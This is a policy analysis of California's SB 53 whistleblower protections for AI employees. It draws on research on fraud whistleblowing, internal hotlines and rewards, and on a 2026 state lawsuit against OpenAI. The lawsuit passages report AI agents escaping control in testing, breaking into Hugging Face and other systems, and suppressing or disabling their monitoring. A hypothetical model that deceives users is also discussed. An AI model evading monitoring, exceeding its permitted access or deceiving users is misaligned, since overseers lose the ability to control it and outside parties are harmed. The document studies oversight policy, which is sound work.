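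Protecting only employees who turn out to be right would be a bad rule for AI, though these results might seem to favor it. Someone who sees early signs of deception in a model can't know what an investigation will find. Mechtenberg and colleagues don't recommend the rule either, and they note that a whistleblower may have to wait painfully long for a court to establish the facts.

SB 53 is also likely to attract fewer false reports than the experiment suggests. In the laboratory, an employee could lie and still get protection, whereas SB 53 requires reasonable cause. Protected employees in the laboratory could not be dismissed at all. Under SB 53, a company can still dismiss a poor performer if it can prove it would have done so anyway, so that person has less to gain from inventing a danger.

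However, honest mistakes could cause some of the same trouble. Every false report in the experiment was a lie, because the employees knew exactly what their employers had done, but AI employees often have to guess. If most of their warnings prove unfounded, officials may start to ignore them, even if the employees are sincere. SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee should limit this problem.

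### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They took the cases from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, and searched about 800 news articles per case to find out who first revealed each alleged fraud. Management or the board revealed 64 of them. The table shows who revealed the other 152.

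| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% |
| Journalists and other media | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 7% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11% |

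Employees revealed one in six of these frauds, more than any other group. That share is still low for the people with the best access to information, since a company can hardly commit a large fraud without several employees knowing. The true share may be higher, because employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists.

Dyck and colleagues credit whoever first exposed a scandal, who isn't always the person the public remembers. They credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, although the media called the Enron executive Sherron Watkins the whistleblower. Similarly, outside researchers were the first to expose OpenAI's agents on the German wiki.

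The closest test of a law like SB 53 is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which began protecting employees of public companies who report fraud in 2002. Employees revealed 21 of 114 frauds (18%) before the act and 5 of 38 (13%) after it. The drop could easily be chance, since employees revealed only five frauds in the later period. Auditors also began catching more frauds, which would lower employees' share even if just as many of them came forward. Still, there is no sign of the increase that a successful protection law should have produced.

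"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" suggests that job protection does little for employees whose colleagues will shun them and whose careers may stall anyway. It also doesn't help if the scandal bankrupts the company. In the paper's sample, 82% of the employees who gave their names said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Many said they wouldn't blow the whistle again.

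Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, after new rules gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud and barred them from selling consulting services to the companies they audited. Several reforms took effect together, so it is unclear which of them caused the increase. But the contrast suggests that California gave up a lot when it kept the whistleblower protections in SB 53 and dropped the audits.

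Uncovering problems at AI developers may depend even more on employees than it did at these companies. Short sellers and analysts can study the accounts that public companies must publish by law. Outsiders can test a released AI model, but they have no comparable records of what a model does inside the company.

### Internal hotlines and later lawsuits

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million reports made through internal systems at more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and those they did have were smaller.

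CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) summarizes an earlier draft and gives the size of the effect. It compares companies one standard deviation apart in how actively they use their systems, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly active one.

| For the more active company | Over the next year | Over the next three years |
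|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total legal settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

One explanation is that managers learn about problems early enough to fix them. Another is that well-run companies both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. The study can't separate the two, because nobody assigned companies to use their hotlines more. Companies whose accounts showed more signs of manipulated earnings used their hotlines less, which fits either explanation.

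The data came from NAVEX Global, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. NAVEX sells hotlines, including the one Anthropic uses, so it benefits from evidence that they work. Soltes writes in *The Difficulty of Being Good* that, beyond anecdotes, little is broadly known about how well hotlines work.

Even if hotlines prevent lawsuits, the public may learn nothing from them. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that companies with more internal reports also had more reports made to regulators.

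AI developers don't yet publish how many safety reports their staff make, but the research suggests how to interpret such numbers. If one developer announced 200 reports in a year and another announced two, the first may just have staff who expect managers to listen, although many people would assume it was more dangerous.

### Whether rewards help

Unlike some federal programs, SB 53 does not pay whistleblowers. The evidence that payment increases reporting is stronger than the evidence that job protection does.

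Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. This reward matters most in industries that sell a lot to the government. Employees revealed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied (41%), compared with 19 of 135 (14%) in other industries. The gap remained after they controlled for regulation and for how many layers of management each industry has. Seventeen cases is a small sample, though, and healthcare workers may differ from other employees in ways they couldn't measure.

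Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, better isolated the effect of money by using appeals-court decisions that increased the incentives under the False Claims Act. The change therefore didn't depend on what kind of people worked in an industry. After the decisions, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits. The government investigated for longer, joined a larger share of the lawsuits and settled a larger share. If the extra money had mainly attracted baseless claims, those shares should have fallen.

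There is some evidence that rewards also deter misconduct. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee, who found that laws with rewards reduced the probability of accounting fraud by about 7%. These laws also protect whistleblowers from retaliation, so the rewards may not explain the whole reduction.

In an earlier paper, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that only half of the whistleblowers in their False Claims Act sample had reported internally first, and only 30% of the cases ended in a settlement. This gives some support to the common objection that people who expect a reward will skip the company's own channels or invent claims. But people were less likely to report internally at badly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate, so going straight to the government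 may have been sensible.

*For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a model by the researchers Zheng and Nan in which a manager discovers a safety flaw and decides whether to tell a worker who could fix it. If the worker could earn a very large reward by reporting the flaw, the manager may keep it secret. This is only a theory, but such secrecy would be a serious problem at AI companies, where people need to share worrying test results to understand them.

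Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, recommend paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of any penalty that results from their report. They suggest starting with the 10% to 30% that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays and raising the percentage if penalties are too small to provide enough incentive.

SB 53's penalties would be too small to fund large rewards for whistleblowers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo believed he was risking equity worth at least $1.7 million merely to keep his right to criticize OpenAI. A reward of $300,000 might still persuade someone who has already decided to leave. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, draws on information about up to 1,168 whistleblowers under the False Claims Act and finds that they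 could expect about $140,000.

A reward set as a percentage of a penalty also pays nothing if the company has broken no law. A covered employee who makes the kind of report SB 53 newly protects, a warning of a real catastrophic danger, might receive no money. A fixed payment for useful warnings would avoid this, but officials would have to decide which warnings were useful, often before anybody knew whether the danger was real.

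### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker chose 30 people at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Fraud and safety violations were the most common kinds of wrongdoing. For each case, they spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic work.

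Many of the results are ranges because some facts were missing. For example, 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, depending on how many of the unclear cases involved it.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organization they reported | At least 90% |
| Appeared to have at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| First reported inside the organization | 50% |
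| Made their last report to someone outside it | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their careers | 43–57% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on their report | 40–83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The shift from internal to external reporting resembles the pattern at AI companies, where people usually raised a concern internally before they went public. It suggests that a person's first report is often a request to fix something, and that the company's response can determine whether anyone else hears about it. Employees' doubts about whether a report will lead to action also matter, because protection from retaliation doesn't address them.

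The researchers were surprised that only four whistleblowers sought anonymity, two of whom the public later identified. They attribute the low number mostly to their sampling, because named whistleblowers make better news stories. They also think stress may have kept some people from planning carefully. The low number is therefore not good evidence that AI employees don't want anonymous channels.

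Studying only famous whistleblowers exaggerates the success rate even more. Suppose 1,000 employees report serious problems and 100 of them get results. If half of the successful whistleblowers become famous, but only 1% of the others do, the famous group will contain 50 successes and 9 failures. Its success rate will be about 85%, when the rate for all 1,000 is 10%. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only whistleblowers who succeeded, so it can't show what separates them from people who failed or stayed silent.

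Famous cases may also exaggerate the dangers of whistleblowing. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite older research that found retaliation rates of 6% to 38%, well below the rate among the 30. The 2019 paper on the False Claims Act also found milder career damage than earlier studies had. An AI employee who has read only about famous cases might expect more influence and more punishment than most whistleblowers experience.

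Beri and Baker's most practical suggestion for AI is an advice service for employees who aren't sure whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a company has broken the rules. Under SB 53, these employees have to work this out alone or pay a lawyer. Independent advice before reporting could also reduce mistaken warnings, and the Hamburg experiment suggests that officials would then be more willing to investigate the remaining reports.

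### Frances Haugen and Facebook's research

Frances Haugen's disclosures are the closest parallel to an insider reporting a misalignment finding that a company left out of its public reports. Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021. She gave them to the *Wall Street Journal* and the SEC, and later testified to the US Senate.

Some of the documents described Facebook's research on Instagram, which it owns. In one study, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook hadn't published this finding. It replied that the newspaper had misrepresented the research, that the research couldn't show Instagram caused the harm, and that many teenagers had also reported good effects.

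Outsiders could survey teenagers, and some had, but they couldn't have known what Facebook's researchers had told the company. Like a test that finds deception in an AI model, the Instagram study was uncertain evidence about a product already on the market, and no law clearly required the company to publish it.

Haugen found a legal basis for her report by arguing to the SEC that Facebook had misled investors about what it knew. An employee of an AI company could try something similar under SB 53, which bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But that ban wouldn't cover a statement about teenagers' mental health, or about most of the smaller harms a chatbot might cause. SB 53 also wouldn't protect a leak to a newspaper, which is how the public learned about the Instagram research.

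Haugen's documents were essential because without them Facebook could have denied that its researchers were worried, and few people would have known whom to believe. Because the slides were public, other researchers could criticize them, and some agreed with Facebook that the evidence was weak. Several AI safety staff have warned about models without showing any results, which gives outsiders much less to check.

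### How misalignment differs from fraud

Fraud usually leaves a record that contradicts what the company said, such as an invoice for goods that never existed. Everyone who examines the invoice sees the same evidence, and the law clearly prohibits the fraud. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing they reported.

Few people who discover misalignment will be in that position. Suppose an employee finds that a model deceives its users in 3% of runs of a task. An official who repeats the task 20 times has a 54% chance of seeing no deception, and may conclude that the employee was wrong. The official would need 99 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

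Mechtenberg and colleagues ran a version of their experiment that resembles this problem. Only confirmed reports earned protection, and investigations missed real misconduct 30% of the time. Employees reported slightly less of the misconduct, although the difference could have been chance. The share of employers who misbehaved rose from 20% to 32% among those with unproductive employees and from 46% to 65% among the rest, though the first increase fell just short of statistical significance. An authority that often fails to confirm true reports may therefore deter less misconduct, even if employees keep reporting.

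Seeing a model's deception wouldn't settle how dangerous the model is. A company accused of fraud can dispute what happened or who knew, but one accused of hiding misalignment can admit that its model deceived people in 3% of runs and still argue that the test was unrealistic, that newer safeguards prevent the deception, or that it doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. Those arguments may be good, but to judge them an investigator would need the exact model version, the instructions it received and the results of every run, including those in which it behaved well.

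## What the state can do with a report

An investigator who receives an employee's report about a model will usually need records that only the company has. California's attorney general can subpoena those records and can sue if they show that the company broke the law. SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to do either, and it has no procedure for handling a warning about a danger that doesn't involve a violation of the law.

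### From the hotline onwards

If the researcher who found the missing test calls the attorney general's hotline, staff refer the call to whichever authority is best placed to review it. For a breach of SB 53, that is probably the attorney general's own lawyers, because nobody else can sue for the act's penalties. The researcher may hear nothing after that. A company must send monthly updates to someone who uses its internal process, but the act doesn't require the attorney general to reply or to meet any deadline. The act also doesn't clearly require the attorney general to review the report, though OES must review every incident report from a developer.

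The attorney general or OES may send the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. Under section 22757.13, which CounselStack reproduces, they must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The section doesn't list the researcher's identity. This may be an oversight, because the rules for the attorney general's yearly summary, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, protect the "confidentiality of a covered employee". Officials would probably remove the researcher's name before sending the report, but if only six people knew about the test, recipients could still work out who wrote it.

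A covered employee's report under SB 53's whistleblower chapter is exempt from the California Public Records Act, so officials can refuse a records request for it from a journalist or the company. The attorney general can still use the facts in a lawsuit. The exemption covers only these reports, so a product engineer's report under section 1102.5 would need some other exemption, such as one for investigators' files. A federal agency that receives a copy will follow federal records law, not California's.

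SB 53 creates three kinds of confidential document, and the state can do different things with each.

| Document | Who receives it | Who else may see it | Yearly summary from 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee's report | Attorney general | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Yes, by the attorney general |
| Developer's incident report | OES | The same | Yes, by OES |
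| Developer's summary of risk from internal use | OES | People with a specific need to know | No |

Dividing the documents between two offices could slow an investigation. If an employee reports that the company hid an incident, the attorney general has to ask OES whether the company reported it. That should be easy, because the act lets OES share incident reports with state agencies. The summaries of risk from internal use are harder to share, because the act restricts access to them and doesn't list them among the documents that either office may pass on. A lawyer investigating a danger inside the company would probably have a good enough reason to see a summary, but would first have to know that it existed.

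### The first yearly summaries

From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about covered employees' reports. OES must do the same for critical safety incidents. No early version of the attorney general's report seems to have appeared by the start of December 2026, so nobody outside the state government knows how many employees, if any, used the new protections in their first year.

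*California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a guide by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes the attorney general's summaries as documents to be published. The act only requires the attorney general to send them to the legislature and the governor, although such reports normally become public.

The summary's count could be too low. It covers only reports that the attorney general has reviewed, so if ten employees send reports and the office reviews four, the published figure may be four. It also covers only reports made under SB 53's whistleblower chapter, so it may leave out an engineer who isn't a covered employee and reports a broken promise under section 1102.5.

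Aggregating the reports will hide even more. If the summary lists three reports of skipped tests, readers won't know whether three people at one company complained about the same test, which would suggest a serious problem at that developer, or three companies each skipped one, which would suggest a habit across the industry. Naming the companies would make this clear, but it might also expose the people who filed the reports, because the act covers only about five companies and their safety teams are small.

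The two summaries could be more useful together. If OES recorded no incidents in a year when several employees told the attorney general about unreported ones, legislators would have a good reason to hold a hearing. They could make this comparison only if the attorney general broke the reports down by subject, which the act doesn't require.

### Dangers that break no law

The attorney general's next steps on the missing test are fairly clear. The office can compare the company's published framework with its transparency report, subpoena the test records, and ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

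Suppose a covered employee reports that a released model gives customers expert instructions for making a nerve agent, and the company hasn't broken a promise or lied. SB 53 protects the employee. But the Institute for Law & AI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. SB 53 doesn't protect employees who send such warnings to OES, so OES would probably see this one only if the attorney general passed it on.

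The employee could go to a federal authority instead, but the act doesn't name one. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI found that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over these risks. Police would presumably act if someone were about to use the nerve agent, but stopping an attack is different from making a company fix its model. Cities can't fill the gap with their own rules, because SB 53 overrides local laws adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

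A warning without legal force could still have some effect. If the attorney general wrote to the company about the nerve agent, the company couldn't later claim that nobody had told it, and it would find it harder to defend a public claim that the model was safe. The governor or legislators could also pressure the company. All of this depends on officials choosing to act.

The attorney general can also try older and more general laws, as he did against OpenAI in November.

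### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

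The complaint calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but removed safeguards during experiments, failed to follow its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also describes attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases that store sensitive health information, and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The state still has to prove these allegations.

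The caption of California's complaint against OpenAI cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, roughly a condition that harms or endangers the community. Because the first law covers any unlawful practice, the state could use it to raise a breach of SB 53. But no such claim appears in the news reports on the suit, including Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, and Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

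Some of the allegations would fit SB 53 well. If any of the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly ignored were in its frontier AI framework, ignoring them would violate the act. In the press coverage, Bonta hasn't explained his choice of laws, but there are plausible reasons for it. OES had already said that the break-in fell below the reporting threshold, and the Midas Project's complaint had shown how a company can dispute the wording of its own framework. Under the general laws, the state also doesn't have to show that a catastrophic risk existed.

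The older laws have smaller penalties. Smalley reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to equal the maximum penalty for a single breach of SB 53. The difference may not matter much, since a misleading statement to millions of customers could count as many violations. For safety, the state's most important request is for a court order to change OpenAI's practices. The state also wants the return of money that people and organizations lost and, according to Boone, any profits from the practices it calls risky.

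OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is the most important new fact in the complaint. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), Attorney General Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure doesn't show how serious the other incidents were, and some may have been as harmless as an agent opening a forbidden web page.

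SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of them, because a loss of control that injures nobody usually isn't a critical safety incident. California appears to have learned how many there were because its attorney general was investigating, and he might never have investigated if Hugging Face hadn't noticed the break-in.

Bonta also points to OpenAI's own announcements. Boone writes that in early October the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That sounds closer to a critical safety incident than the break-in did, because an agent that switches off its monitoring is getting around the developer's controls. Whether it qualifies would depend on whether the agent used deception and whether this raised the risk of catastrophe.

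The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress will lead to a catastrophic loss of control very soon. They are giving their view of where AI is heading and don't describe anything that happened inside the company. The facts in the complaint's opening pages seem to come mainly from OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers.

That doesn't rule out help from an employee. Investigators could have learned where to look from a secret report that doesn't appear in a public court document. Insiders could also be important at trial, where the state will have to support its claims about OpenAI's culture. Public documents can show that agents escaped, but internal emails or witnesses would be much better evidence that managers knew about the danger and went ahead to save time.

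An employee's report could also help the state write more specific subpoenas. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) focuses on the claim that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. The state complains that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. An investigator who asks for "all incidents" invites a long argument about what counts as an incident. If an employee has told the investigator that staff discussed a particular alert on 27 June, the investigator can ask for that alert and every reply to it, and the company will find it much harder to respond with only public information.

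Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, objected that the state seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that all the leading AI labs have acknowledged. The company says it has published a technical report and a separate independent report, strengthened safeguards, notified affected organizations, and created a framework for disclosing misalignment. It also says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so.

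OpenAI has a point about its competitors, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organizations' systems during tests. That may be a reason to investigate Anthropic too, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards. OpenAI's statement also doesn't explain the 80 incidents. The two sides contradict each other about whether OpenAI cooperated, and the subpoenas and replies that could settle the question aren't public. Barmann notes that the state sued two months after announcing its investigation. Lawyers for a large company can spend that long arguing about which documents to hand over, so if OpenAI had provided little by November, it might have been obstructing the investigation or still negotiating.

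**What a win could change.** If the court agrees that reckless testing of AI models is a public nuisance, the attorney general will have a way to act on some dangers that no AI law covers. Employees might also benefit, because a product engineer who reported similar testing under section 1102.5 would have a better argument that it was illegal. But a court could decide that the break-in harmed the public too little to be a nuisance. Public nuisance law would also be harder to apply to the nerve agent example than to AI agents that have already attacked other people's computers.

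### A letter from fifteen other states

A separate group of 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI after the break-in. The group includes Texas, Florida and Utah but not California, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all relevant documents and communications, and to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe. They also called on the company to protect employees from retaliation if they report "unlawful or harmful conduct".

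Pennsylvania's announcement wrongly says that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, which never went on sale, but the demands don't depend on this mistake. The demand about documents may have the most practical effect. A company that deletes messages after receiving such a letter will have trouble persuading a court that it did so innocently, and the messages it keeps could later support an employee's account.

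The demand about employees covers more than SB 53 does, since it includes harmful conduct that is neither illegal nor catastrophic. But a demand doesn't give anyone in San Francisco a right to sue, and accepting the states' invitation could be risky. The reference to the attorney general in section 1107.1 most naturally means California's, so a covered employee who told the attorney general of Texas about a danger that broke no law would probably be unprotected. Reporting a violation of law would be safer because of section 1102.5, although a court might have to decide whether that section covers reports to another state's officials.

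### Who would read the report

A warning about deceptive behavior in a model is useful only if someone in the government can understand it. Ganz and Koch wrote after the act passed that California had barely any of the expertise needed, and that the attorney general's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. They also cite a survey by AIWI, Koch's own organization, in which every respondent from a frontier AI company was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Employees who expect nothing to come of a report have little reason to risk their careers by making one. However, Ganz and Koch don't give the number of respondents, and people who answer an advocacy group's survey may be unusually pessimistic.

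OES has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's November report on implementing SB 53. The state may find it hard to keep such people, because another of the report's writers has moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI.

The act doesn't give OES much information. OES's reporting form has to ask only for the date of an incident, why it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more can amend its report but doesn't have to. Ganz and Koch seem too optimistic in believing that OES can make companies provide more by specifying the details of their risk assessments. The only regulations that the section on OES expressly lets it make are about when federal reporting rules can replace California's.

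In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues argue that the choices California makes now will shape how it manages AI risks for years. One is how officials should decide which information about incidents to look at first. They also urge the state to build its ability to evaluate models and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

California's "trust, but verify" approach is weaker on verification. The act gives neither office a right to inspect a model, and the lawsuit suggests that subpoenas can be slow. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that the two offices share expertise and work together closely. For an employee's report, this would mean having a specialist ready to question the employee early, while the model and its test results still exist. Without a specialist, the attorney general's lawyers may prioritize reports about missed deadlines and missing documents, which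 they can judge themselves, over reports about what a model does.

### Changes to the law since summer 2026

OpenAI asked California on 21 August to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wants the law to require models to be monitored during training and evaluation for serious events, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

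This was a sharp change from a year earlier, when OpenAI (2025) urged Governor Newsom to avoid state requirements that duplicated or conflicted with those of similar democracies, and pointed to its plan to sign the EU's code of practice. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply, though he accepted that the rules might also be needed for safety. The effect on smaller competitors would be limited if California applied the rules only to large frontier developers.

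OpenAI's proposals, as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes them, don't mention employees, but they could help whistleblowers by giving them more violations to report. If the law had required monitoring during tests, the staff who noticed agents exchanging messages in May could have reported poor monitoring without having to argue that the messages pointed to a catastrophe.

The legislature ended its 2026 session ten days after OpenAI's post. It passed two bills on AI audits, AB 1405 and SB 813, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes as creating a state-recognized auditing framework with independent verification organizations. The law firm's main takeaways list no change to SB 53. On 30 September, the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) celebrated the latest signings, but its headline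 is about worker protections. SB 947, which Newsom signed that day, was meant to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people.

The audit laws could partly make up for the independent audits that legislators cut from SB 53. How far they do depends on whether frontier developers must take part. Despite its headline, CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office describes the laws as setting standards. WilmerHale says only that outside audits "may become" a more important part of compliance. Even voluntary audits could give some protection to employees who report.

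SB 53 also lets a developer follow federal standards for reporting incidents instead of California's, if OES has designated the federal law, regulation or guidance document that contains them. OES may do this if the federal standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. They don't have to require reports to California, so OES could stop receiving reports from a developer that chose them. But a developer that chose the federal standards and then failed to meet them would violate SB 53, even if the standards were only guidance. Its employees could report that to the attorney general, as they could any other violation of the act.

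Congress could override California's law, as the three-year plan by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would do. Barmann writes that a comprehensive AI bill was still pending in Congress in mid-November, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. WilmerHale describes AI executives meeting President Trump in late September to endorse an approach that favors industry self-regulation.

If Congress overrode state AI laws, Bonta's lawsuit might survive even if SB 53 did not, because the laws it cites apply to every business and were not written for AI. The attorney general could still investigate an AI company that deceived its customers. But covered employees might lose their protection for reporting a catastrophic danger, and the state would have to find out about such dangers in some other way.
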